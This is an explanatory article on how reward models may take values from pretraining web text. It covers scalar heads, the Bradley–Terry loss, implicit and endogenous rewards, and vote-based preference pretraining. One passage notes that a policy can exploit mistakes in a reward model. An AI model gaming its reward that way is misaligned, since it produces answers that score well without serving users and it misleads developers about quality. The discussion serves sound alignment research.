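# The values reward models take from web text before preference training

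## How can a reward model hold values before anyone has labelled a preference?

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. AI developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and sometimes just to pick the best of several candidate answers. To build a reward model, developers usually ask people to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, then fit the model to their choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert named after the whole procedure, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

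Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a large share of the public web, where people write a great deal about what is admirable, shameful or worth wanting. Some of those views may still influence the reward model's scores after preference training, so its values may not come only from the people who compared the answers.

### From predicting text to scoring it

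During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Training repeats this step over an enormous corpus. Nobody marks any of the text as good or bad, but the model cannot predict human writing well without picking up how people evaluate things. For example, after "the cruelty of the guards was", "appalling" is a much better guess than "delightful".

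A pretrained model only continues text, so when given a request, it might carry on writing the request instead of answering it. Developers usually follow pretraining with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on example prompts paired with suitable answers so that it responds to requests. A reward model can start from either kind of language model, and the one it starts from is called its base model.

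Developers turn a language model into a reward model by replacing its last layer and keeping everything beneath it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides a language model into a large network, which turns the text so far into a list of numbers (the hidden representation), and an output matrix, which turns those numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, describe replacing the output matrix with a linear layer, called the scalar head, that maps the hidden representation of the last token to a single number.

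An experiment on models that judge descriptions of images suggests how little the head has to add. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) froze a network of about two billion weights and trained only a head of 2,048 weights on one of its intermediate layers. Each training pair set a real web caption against the same caption with a detail changed, such as a red fence turned blue. The same recipe on a 32-billion-weight network beat OpenAI's older GPT-4o by 6.6 points on a standard test of such judges. A few thousand weights cannot store much knowledge about images, so the frozen network must have supplied nearly all of it. However, two heads trained on different subsets of the altered captions reached similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations (descriptions of things not in the picture). The same frozen network can therefore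 support different rewards, depending on the training pairs.

A reward model's new scalar head normally starts with random weights, so its scores before preference training mean nothing and, strictly speaking, the model has no values yet. But the network already represents some responses as similar and others as very different. When training raises the score of one response, the scores of responses with similar representations tend to rise too, including responses on subjects that no labeller ever saw. Almost any set of labels could therefore bring out a leaning already present in the network. This account is plausible, but nobody has yet traced the mechanism in detail. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) list exactly how values pass from the pretrained language model to the reward model as an open question.

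### What training on preferences does

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label indicating which is better. The label may come from a person or another AI system. Lambert points out that the winning response only has to be better than the alternative shown, so it can still be wrong.

To learn from such pairs, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the formula gives the probability that a judge prefers A as

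P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice. Suppose the model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives a probability of σ(1.5), or about 0.82, that the labeller prefers A. The loss is about 0.20 if the labeller did prefer A and about 1.70 if the labeller preferred B, in which case training pushes the scores towards the opposite order. The push on the gap between the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the labeller didn't make, so it is about four and a half times as strong when the labeller prefers B (0.82 against 0.18). Pairs that the model already orders correctly change it little, and training doesn't directly correct a leaning that no pair contradicts.

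Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, because 102.0 and 100.5 also differ by 1.5. Lambert states that, in general, only differences in scores matter. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* that the arbitrary constant can vary from prompt to prompt, and they penalise large scores during training to keep the scale from drifting. A score of 2.0 for an answer that praises loyalty is therefore uninformative about a reward model's values unless one knows how other answers to the same prompt scored.

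Once trained, the reward model scores answers written by the policy, the language model being trained, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. This discourages the policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward model and helps it keep its earlier abilities. Pretraining can therefore influence the final system through both the penalty, which keeps the policy close to one pretrained model, and the scores, which come from another (or from a second copy of the same one).

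### How much text, and how many labels

The two kinds of training differ greatly in scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports pretraining the smaller model on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. DeepSeek then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning guided by reward models. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports about 12 trillion pretraining tokens for another recent model.

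Preference datasets run from tens of thousands of pairs to tens of millions. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on one public set of about 77,000 pairs and on portions of another with about 850,000. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used AI systems under human guidance to assemble 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them, according to the work's conference abstract, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

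Preference pairs can be roughly converted to tokens. Christian and colleagues capped each sequence at 1,024 tokens, so each of their pairs held at most about 2,000. At that length, 77,000 pairs would contain about 160 million tokens, or about 0.0005% of the larger DeepSeek corpus. Even 26 million pairs would make up less than 0.2% of it.

Christian and colleagues cite this disparity, "many orders of magnitude", as a reason why preference training cannot easily override what a model learned in pretraining. The ratio suggests this but doesn't prove it. Preference training comes last and acts directly on the score, while pretraining acts on token prediction, and a small amount of data added late can change a model a great deal. Fan and colleagues used only 11 million tokens to train their reward models and raised average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a common test of reward models, by up to 7.7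 points. Researchers therefore have to measure whether preference labels override the values learned in pretraining.

### Three routes from web text to reward

Most reward models start from a network already trained on web text. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains that developers usually fine-tune a large language model because it already has the understanding of meaning needed to judge a response. They cannot easily take that understanding without also taking whatever else the model learned from the text. A network that represents what a eulogy or a complaint means presumably also represents what the writer approved of.

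Web text can enter again through preference-model pretraining, an extra stage that trains on comparisons drawn from the web before any preference labels are used. Fan and colleagues tried a version that used no human judgment. They split passages of mathematical web text in two, then treated the true continuation of each opening as the preferred response and continuations from elsewhere in the batch as rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry loss works the same way on these pairs as on labelled ones. They did not train a language model to predict the text.

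Forum votes are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues took questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, sampled two answers to each, and counted the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. This gave them roughly 15 million pairs. A vote is a human judgment, and a more explicit one than a sentence of praise in an essay. But no developer recruited the voters, instructed them or asked them to compare two answers, and they would have voted the same way if reward models had never existed. It therefore makes sense to count votes as part of the web text and to keep the word "label" for judgments that people were asked to make in order to train a reward model. A reader who counts votes as labels will attribute more of a vote-trained model's values to human preference data, and Wang and colleagues themselves refer to human preferences throughout.

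The remaining route needs no reward training, because a reward can be read from the probabilities a language model already assigns. *TOPReward* (2026), a robotics paper, shows a pretrained model a video of a robot, states that the robot completes a given task, and takes the probability of the answer "True" as the reward. Another method compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same response. The mathematics of the drift penalty allows the logarithm of their ratio to serve as a reward. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) find in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that implicit rewards of this second kind generally judge responses less well than separately trained reward models do. They are still useful for research because they let researchers study a base model's leanings without preference labels. However, a language model gives high probability to what people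 tend to write, and people write at length about things they deplore, so a high probability does not necessarily reflect approval.

### Values, competence and style

Inherited values are systematic leanings in a reward model's scores that come from its base model and not from preference labels. A leaning is systematic if it recurs over many prompts and wordings, since any network will produce an occasional strange score. To test whether a leaning comes from the base model, researchers can train two reward models in the same way on the same preference pairs, starting from different base models, and see whether their scores still differ in a consistent direction. Christian and colleagues did this and found, for example, that reward models built on Meta's Llama favour words about individual achievement and freedom more than those built on Google's Gemma, which favour words about love and relationships.

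A reward model can inherit competence as well as values from its base model. A base model trained on more mathematics will probably be better at judging proofs, and a reward model that scores a correct proof above a faulty one shows competence. Whether a proof is correct is a matter of fact, and developers can train for correctness directly. Lambert describes outcome reward models, whose labels record only whether an answer is correct. No such fact settles whether freedom is greater than love. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their evaluations between "objective" tests, which have an answer key, and "subjective" tests, which record what some group of people or AI judges preferred.

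Preferences about style also need to be separated from values. Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers regardless of content. This can come from the labels, because annotators tend to prefer such answers too, but it can evidently also depend on the base model. Li and colleagues applied one recipe to two sizes of the same model family and found that scores fell with length in the smaller model (a correlation of −0.57) and rose with it in the larger (+0.44). This is a consistent difference between base models, but it has nothing to do with what either model treats as good. Researchers who find that one reward model scores affectionate answers above terse ones therefore need to check that they have not just measured length. Testing single words, as Christian and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem.

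Competence and values are sometimes hard to distinguish. A model needs competence to recognise that a request is dangerous and a value that leads it to refuse, and benchmarks that award a point for the refusal do not measure the two separately.

### Labels, base model or web text

The statement that a reward model "got its values from the internet" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

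If a value comes from the labels, it should change when the labels change and the base model stays fixed. This test doesn't fully separate the effect of labels from that of web text, because AI systems now supply many of the labels. Zhong and colleagues describe an early case in which a language model judged harmlessness and people judged helpfulness. That language model had its own pretraining corpus, so a value may reach a reward model through its labels but originate in web text used to train a different model.

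Researchers can show that a value comes from the base model by changing the base model while keeping the labels and training procedure fixed. If the scores shift consistently, the base model caused the difference, but this test doesn't identify which feature of the base model was responsible.

Evidence about base models does not establish that a value comes from web text. Base models from different companies differ in architecture, vocabulary and instruction tuning as well as in their corpora, and a corpus is seldom an unfiltered copy of the web. Solar Open 2, for example, started with some of an earlier model's weights. It was trained on a broad mixture, then on another trillion tokens from the same corpus filtered to a stricter quality threshold, with reasoning and agent data added near the end. Any of these steps could have introduced a leaning in the model. To attribute the leaning to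 web text, a researcher would have to change only the text and find that the reward model's scores changed as a result.

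## How does predicting text turn into a reward?

Researchers can compute a reward from two things a network learns in pretraining. The first is its hidden representations, which a scalar head converts into a score. The second is the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations, which can be converted into a score without a scalar head or preference labels.

### What the scalar head can use

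The score is a weighted sum. If h(x, y) is the hidden representation of prompt x followed by response y, and u is the head's list of weights, then

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Geometrically, u is a direction in the space of representations, and a response scores highly if its representation lies far along that direction. If the network gives two responses the same representation, no head can score them differently.

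*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* works out what a single training step does to a response outside the training data. Suppose the step uses a preferred response A and a rejected response B, and the network beneath the head stays fixed. For a small step, the score of some other response C changes by

Δr(C) = η · g · [h(C) · (h(A) − h(B))],

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability the model gave to the choice the labeller didn't make. Whatever A and B have in common cancels. What remains is the network's own way of representing how they differ, and every other response moves up or down according to how much of that difference it contains.

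To see how this could pass on a value, suppose a network represents each text with only two numbers. It places a warm answer at (1.0, 0.6) and a curt one at (1.0, −0.2), so the difference is (0, 0.8). If a labeller prefers the warm answer, the score of a sentence praising friendship at (0.3, 0.5) rises by 0.4ηg. If another network placed the answers at the same points but the sentence at (0.5, 0), the same label would leave the sentence's score unchanged. A label about tone can therefore also raise the score of praise for friendship, depending on how the network represents the texts.

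Developers usually train the whole network, not just the head, which adds terms to the equation that depend on the architecture and are hard to interpret. In the same paper's experiments, all the weights could change, and the results still matched the prediction. The researchers wrote four responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, trained reward models to prefer agreement, and tested them on paraphrases that used different words. Reward models with a scalar head ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The direction that best separated the original responses also put the paraphrases in the right order, every time for instruction-tuned networks and about 97% of the time for pretrained ones. Evidently, predicting text was enough to place different ways of agreeing near one another.

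### Moral directions in pretrained networks

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looks for directions that correspond to moral concerns. It uses moral foundations theory from psychology, which divides morality into five kinds of concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It covers seven pretrained models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and the instruction-tuned version of each.

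For each foundation, the researchers wrote about 200 short scenarios, plus a control set about breaches of social convention. They ran the scenarios through a network and recorded its internal activity at the last token. To find the direction for a foundation such as care, they subtracted the average activity for the contrasting scenarios from the average for the care scenarios at each layer. They then gave the network only the text of Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and measured how far along each direction each post's representation fell.

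In all seven pretrained networks, and for all five foundations, the labelled posts lay further along the matching direction on average than the comparison posts did. The gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. It was largest for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B and generally smallest for loyalty, which had a median of 0.24. For the weakest combinations of network and foundation, a random post about the foundation would outrank a random comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yu and colleagues took each figure from the layer where the separation was greatest, which somewhat inflates the numbers.

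These directions also affect how the networks answer questions. Yu and colleagues added a direction to a network's activity while it filled in a standard questionnaire on moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. The directions already existed before instruction tuning, but tuning changed them. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and reduced the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. A reward model built on an instruction-tuned network therefore starts with a somewhat different representation of morality than one built on the pretrained version.

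However, a direction that picks out posts about care identifies only their topic, and people write about cruelty both to condemn it and to excuse it. A reward model's scalar head can give the direction positive, negative or zero weight, and the study included no reward models, so it doesn't show which. The study is good evidence that pretraining supplies moral distinctions that preference labels can use, but much weaker evidence that it also supplies a preference for one side of them.

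### A reward from two models

Probabilities do come with an order, since a model gives one answer a higher probability than another. The link to reward comes from the drift-penalised training that developers use to tune a policy. Fix a prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to response y and q(y) the probability that the tuned model gives to it. Training looks for the q that maximises

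Σ q(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)],

where both sums run over all possible responses. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The developers choose the positive number β, and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

Multiplying everything by β and collecting the terms under one logarithm gives

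Σ q(y) log [p(y) exp(β r(y)) / q(y)].

The quantities p(y) exp(β r(y)) are not yet probabilities, because they don't add up to one. Let Z be their sum, and let t(y) = p(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z. The objective is then log Z minus the divergence of q from t. Only the divergence depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q equals t. The best policy is therefore

q(y) = p(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z,

the starting model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. For two responses A and B, this means

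q(A) / q(B) = [p(A) / p(B)] × exp(β (r(A) − r(B))).

When A and B receive the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model. If the starting model makes A ten times as likely as B, then at β = 1, B's reward must be 2.3 higher than A's to make them equally likely. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

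The formula also runs backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took logarithms and solved for the reward. In the notation used here, the result is

r(y) = (1/β) log [q(y) / p(y)] + (1/β) log Z.

Z depends on the prompt but not on the response, so the last term is the same for every response to a given prompt and cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining log-ratio into that loss and trained a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They proved that, under mild assumptions, log-ratios of this kind can express any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt.

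The position of β varies between papers. Rafailov and colleagues use β as the weight of the penalty, so they have exp(r/β) in the first formula and β in front of the log-ratio in the second. Christian and colleagues use exp(βr), as this section does, but print β in front of the log-ratio where 1/β belongs. This error changes the scale of the rewards but not their order.

Suppose a prompt asks for the finest human quality in one word. The first model gives "courage" a probability of 0.10 and the second gives it 0.30. The log-ratio is log 3 = 1.10, so at β = 1 the implicit reward of "courage" is 1.10 plus the prompt's constant. At β = 2 the 1.10 would become 0.55, because a weaker penalty lets a smaller reward produce the same shift. If the probability of "patience" falls from 0.20 to 0.10, its log-ratio is −0.69. The constant cancels when the two rewards are subtracted, so at β = 1 the gap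 between them is 1.79, and a Bradley–Terry judge with these rewards would choose "courage" over "patience" with a probability of 0.86.

Christian and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, the formula applies to any two models, even if they come from rival companies and neither was trained from the other. In that case, the implicit reward is the one that would have turned one model into the other. The reward also depends on which model is used for comparison. Against a third model that gives "courage" a probability of 0.50, the second model's 0.30 yields a reward of −0.51 instead of +1.10. Because only the ratio counts, a nonsense token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003 gets the same reward as "courage". Christian and colleagues therefore weight each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities before they look for values in it.

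### A reward inside a single model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that a single model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward, without needing a second model for comparison. They call this the endogenous reward and show that it matches the reward that offline inverse reinforcement learning would find.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an expert's recorded behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour under a given reward. The offline version works from a fixed record, which here is the training text. The experts are whoever wrote the text, and each token is a decision based on the text so far. The theory assumes that the expert picks token a, given the text so far (s), with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Q is the reward for that token plus the value of everything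 that can follow it, and α sets how random the choices are.

The established method searches for the Q that maximises, summed over every token in the record,

Q(s, a) − α log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α),

where the sum runs over all tokens a′ in the vocabulary. A language model works in much the same way. It computes a number for each token, called a logit, then exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to get probabilities. With the logits in place of Q, the expression above is exactly α times the log-probability of the token that the writer chose. Maximising it is next-token training. The logits that a model has after pretraining therefore already solve the inverse problem, and this is the whole of the proof.

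Extracting the reward takes one more step. Let V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α), which stands for the value of being in situation s. The reward for a token is Q minus the value of the situation s′ that it leads to:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′),

where π(a | s) is the model's probability for the token. Over a complete response, every intermediate V appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

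r(response) = α log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt).

For any prompt, the endogenous reward ranks responses by their probability under the model. If α = 1, the Bradley–Terry formula simplifies to π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)), so the probability that an answer is preferred is proportional to how often the model would write it. In the example above, "courage" is preferred to "patience" with a probability of 0.75 under the second model's reward, and "patience" is preferred to "courage" with a probability of 0.67 under the first model's.

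Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, had already shown that any language model behaves optimally for some reward on tokens, though they add that this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". This is true even of a badly trained model or one with random weights, so the existence of such a reward is not much of a discovery. The endogenous reward is interesting because Li, Xu and colleagues also assume that the training text comes from an expert who pursues one true but unknown reward, with some randomness. If that holds, and the model predicts the expert well, the model's comparisons between responses will be close to the expert's. The theorem bounds the gap between the two preference probabilities by αHε/2, where H is the length of the response in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in log-probability for any token in any context. This bound is loose. With α =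 1, a response of 500 tokens and a worst error of 0.01, the bound is 2.5, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Li, Xu and colleagues also accept that nobody could recover the true reward, even with perfect knowledge of the expert, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain why. It formulates inverse reinforcement learning as next-token training plus a penalty that ties each token's log-probability to the values before and after it. Ordinary next-token training sets this penalty to zero. Without the penalty, one can add any constant to all the logits at some point in a text, which changes the rewards of the tokens on either side of that point but leaves the probabilities the same. *LC-ERD* (2026) claims that the recovered reward is unique, but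 it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and picks the version with the smallest weights. Picking the smallest weights is a convention for choosing among the candidates and gives no new information about the writers.

On RM-Bench, a benchmark that asks which of two responses is better, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.2%. The best of four trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best of three ways of asking the same Qwen model for a verdict scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward was well ahead of the best trained model on chat (84.7% against 69.5%) and somewhat behind it on mathematics, code and safety. When Li, Xu and colleagues used the endogenous reward of a model specialized for mathematics to train that same model, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%.

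The RM-Bench result is limited as evidence about web text for two reasons. The model was instruction-tuned, so its developers had already trained it to give good answers. Li, Xu and colleagues also changed the theorem's score by giving later tokens less weight, so that each token from about the fiftieth onwards counted 3% as much as the first. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel, so the score is no longer the log-probability plus a constant. The benchmark therefore gives more support to a useful scoring method related to the theorem than to the theorem itself.

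### Typical answers and exact wording

If probable text gets a high reward, training on that reward should produce ever more probable text. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, call this triviality bias. They show that when the reward is a model's own log-probability and nothing else restrains the policy, the best strategy is to always choose the most likely token. For example, if three possible continuations have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a policy that samples them at those rates gets an average reward of −1.03, while one that always picks the most likely gets −0.69.

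With a drift penalty, the policy still collapses toward the likeliest text, but more slowly. Putting r(y) = log p(y) into the closed form gives a policy proportional to p(y) raised to the power 1 + β. At β = 1 the three probabilities become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and at β = 10 the likeliest continuation takes more than 99%. This collapse follows from the endogenous reward's assumption that every writer pursues one reward with a little noise. If that were true, the most typical text would be the best text, and training would be right to remove the variety. The collapse is troubling because the assumption describes real writers poorly.

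In practice the damage was smaller than the algebra might suggest. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on good writing, then trained it on its own log-probabilities. Scores from AI judges rose on eight of nine writing measures, although the text became less diverse. Their correction adds a bonus based on the log-ratio between the fine-tuned model and the same model before fine-tuning, and shrinks the bonus for tokens that are already very likely. This raised all nine scores above those of the uncorrected reward. In literature and the arts, the uncorrected reward gained 1.5 points over fine-tuning alone, and the corrected one gained 4.7. Comparing two models removes much of the reward for text that is merely common in both. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025), which proved a similar equivalence for supervised fine-tuning, also measures its reward relative to a baseline.

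Implicit rewards have a different weakness when developers train them on preference pairs. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares reward models that have a scalar head with ones that use the log-ratio between a language model and its starting version, trained on the same pairs with the same loss. The agreement experiment described earlier included both kinds, and both learned the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the models with a head scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%, far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the paraphrases into the wrong order.

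Implicit reward models struggle with paraphrases because tokens compete for probability. A scalar head scores the representation of the whole response, and paraphrases have similar representations. An implicit reward can rise only if particular tokens become more likely, and the probabilities at each position must add up to one. Making "yes" more likely as the opening word leaves less probability for "absolutely", even though the two mean the same thing here. The researchers derived this effect mathematically. They also ruled out a rival explanation, that implicit reward models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In a graph route-finding task, implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but could not produce any.

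With real preference data the gap was smaller and sometimes reversed. After training on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, models with a head were right on 75.2% of new pairs from that dataset and implicit ones on 64.6%. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, accuracy fell to 66.5% and 60.2%. On mathematics and code, which the training had not covered, the implicit models did better, with 72.0% against 62.1%. So implicit rewards are worse only on some tests, but they depend heavily on wording. Anyone who uses them to measure values should expect "liberty" and "freedom" to get different scores for reasons unrelated to politics, and should test many words for each value.

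### Likely and endorsed

Researchers can mathematically derive a reward from any language model, but a high reward doesn't mean that the people who wrote the training text approved of what is being scored. In inverse reinforcement learning, "reward" means anything that would explain why a writer chose a token. A court reporter who writes that the defendant strangled his wife chooses the verb because it is accurate. That choice raises the token's probability in the same way as sincere praise does, and the theorem gives no way to separate the two. To learn how often web text endorses what it describes, researchers have to study the text itself.

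A well-chosen prompt narrows the problem. If the prompt asks for the greatest thing in the world, a likely answer is at least one that the model predicts somebody would give. But that prediction depends on who seems to be speaking. Li, Xu and colleagues gave one model instructions suited to different fields and tested each version on preferences from those fields. With academic instructions, its endogenous reward agreed with academic preferences 76.9% of the time, compared with 32.0% with instructions for literature and art. The same weights can evidently produce many different rewards, so a statement about the values in a model's probabilities is incomplete without the prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own endogenous reward may amplify biases from its training data, rewarding itself for text that fits its learned patterns but is false or harmful.

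These probabilities also differ from the scores of an ordinary reward model. The probabilities come from the output matrix, which a reward model replaces with a scalar head that learns from preference labels to use the same representations differently. A base model that makes "courage" more likely than "patience" might well pass that tendency on to the reward model, but none of the theorems above implies that it will, and only measurements on trained reward models can show whether it does.

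## What do reward models learn when they are trained on web text itself?

The comparisons that train a scalar head usually come from preference labels. Several research groups have instead built comparisons from web text, pairing two passages and treating one as better. They have trained reward models on these pairs before using preference labels, or instead of using them. Depending on how the researchers built the pairs, the better passage can be the answer with more upvotes, the text that came next on the page, or the unaltered caption.

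Training reward models on web text could show directly whether they learn values from it, because researchers can change the text and keep the base model fixed. So far, researchers have mostly measured accuracy on benchmarks instead.

### Votes and reverted edits

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic experimented with preference-model pretraining in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Good labels were expensive, so they wanted reward models that could learn a new task from a few hundred of them. They first trained language models with up to 52 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books. They then trained the models on pairs of texts from three websites before fine-tuning them on the final task.

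Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million pairs. Each answer scored log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus one point if the asker had accepted it. Only answers with different scores were paired, so an answer with 30 upvotes (a score of 5) beat one with 7 (a score of 3), but answers with 6 and 8 upvotes (both 3) were not paired. Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit. Each contained two comment threads that differed only in the last comment, and the thread whose last comment had more upvotes counted as better. The remaining 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, with the restored version counted as better.

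The objective therefore combines different kinds of judgments. A Stack Exchange upvote usually means an answer was useful, while a Reddit upvote may mean a comment was funny or the reader agreed with it. A reverted edit means an editor found the text misleading, false or off topic. About 70% of the pairs came from Stack Exchange, so the objective mainly rewards usefulness to people with questions, often technical ones.

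Askell and colleagues got better results by changing the form of the pairs, a step they call binarisation. Suppose text A beat text B. Instead of training the model to score A above B, they put a word in front of each text and made two new pairs:

GOOD:A over BAD:A

BAD:B over GOOD:B

Both sides of a new pair contain the same text, so the model only has to learn which word fits that text and never has to score A and B on the same scale. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs from a new task, models trained this way were on average about 5 points more accurate than models trained on the original rankings. The difference was about 2 points after 5,000 pairs.

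Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained on rankings has to unlearn them when the new task ranks things differently. They tested this on a toy problem, training a model first on a scrambled version of an arbitrary order of symbols and then on the order itself. The more scrambled the first order was, the more examples the model needed to learn the second. A model that had first learned only which symbols belonged to the better half did worse than one trained on a lightly scrambled order, but better than one trained on a heavily scrambled order. If the same thing happens with forums, votes leave a reward model with a fairly specific order of preference that later training takes some time to overwrite, as one would expect of an inherited value. However, nobody examined what order the model learned from the forums.

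The web stage helped on average across seven tasks: judging summaries, picking the most sensible continuation of a described event, and five sets of moral questions. It helped models with more than about a billion weights, and less with 5,000 fine-tuning pairs than with 500. Training on comparisons alone gave the models an early advantage but eventually made them perform worse than models with no web stage. The researchers fixed this by also training each model to predict the better text in every pair token by token. They think that comparisons alone teach trivial features, such as length, that transfer poorly to new tasks.

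The moral questions come from ETHICS, a collection of datasets about matters such as whether an action is acceptable or whether a claim about what somebody deserves is reasonable. Askell and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labels from ETHICS before testing it, so the results show how quickly a model learns the moral judgments in those labels, not which judgments it would have made after training on the forums alone. They also left out AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was in the wrong, because it overlapped with one of the ETHICS datasets. This kept the test fair but removed some of the site's most explicit moral judgments from the training data. Forums such as relationship_advice, changemyview and philosophy stayed in.

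### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

In 2025, Wang and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company Alibaba, applied the vote-based approach on a much larger scale with WorldPM. They trained language models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, about 30 billion tokens. To choose a forum, they had first trained the same 7-billion-weight model on 800,000 pairs from each candidate. The table shows the percentage accuracy of these reward models on three tests: votes from Chatbot Arena (a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers), questions with an answer key, and RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models.

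| Training pairs | Chatbot Arena votes | Questions with an answer key | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |

The base model and the number of pairs stayed the same, so most of the difference must come from the forum. The choice of web text evidently affects which answers a reward model prefers. But the forums may differ in how reliable their votes are rather than in what their users value. When Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to remove doubtful pairs, the Quora model improved on every benchmark, while the Stack Exchange model improved clearly only on the questions with an answer key.

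The mathematics row is the most informative about values. A reward model trained only on votes on mathematics answers agreed with Chatbot Arena visitors as often as one trained on the whole of Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. But answers about mathematics rarely take a side on loyalty or freedom, so the model probably carried over an ability to recognise relevant, careful and correct answers. This ability is competence in the sense used here, and it could improve a great deal without any change in the model's values.

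Results from the full training run fit this reading. As the number of pairs grew, models of every size got steadily better at adversarial tests, where the worse answer is well written but contains a planted error or misses the point. On the six objective tests, which have an answer key, the smallest model didn't improve on any, the middle one improved slightly on two, and the largest improved on all of them. Values would be most likely to matter on subjective tests, which are based on the preferences of people or AI judges, but training on 15 million votes didn't visibly improve models of any size on these.

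Wang and colleagues partly attribute this to style. Training weakened WorldPM's preference for long answers, while Chatbot Arena visitors and AI judges still favored them, which lowered the model's scores. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-weight model did better than the 7-billion-weight one on most subjective tests, but more training data still brought no improvement. They list emotional preferences and cultural tendencies among the influences they couldn't adjust for. A difference in values between Stack Exchange voters and the people behind the tests could therefore be part of the explanation, but the study didn't measure this.

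WorldPM's treatment of length changed during training. Wang and colleagues divided held-out Stack Exchange pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer won and only 57% of those where the shorter one did. A judge that always chose the longer answer would score 100% and 0%, so the model had learned something besides length but still relied on it heavily. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same for the rest of training, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

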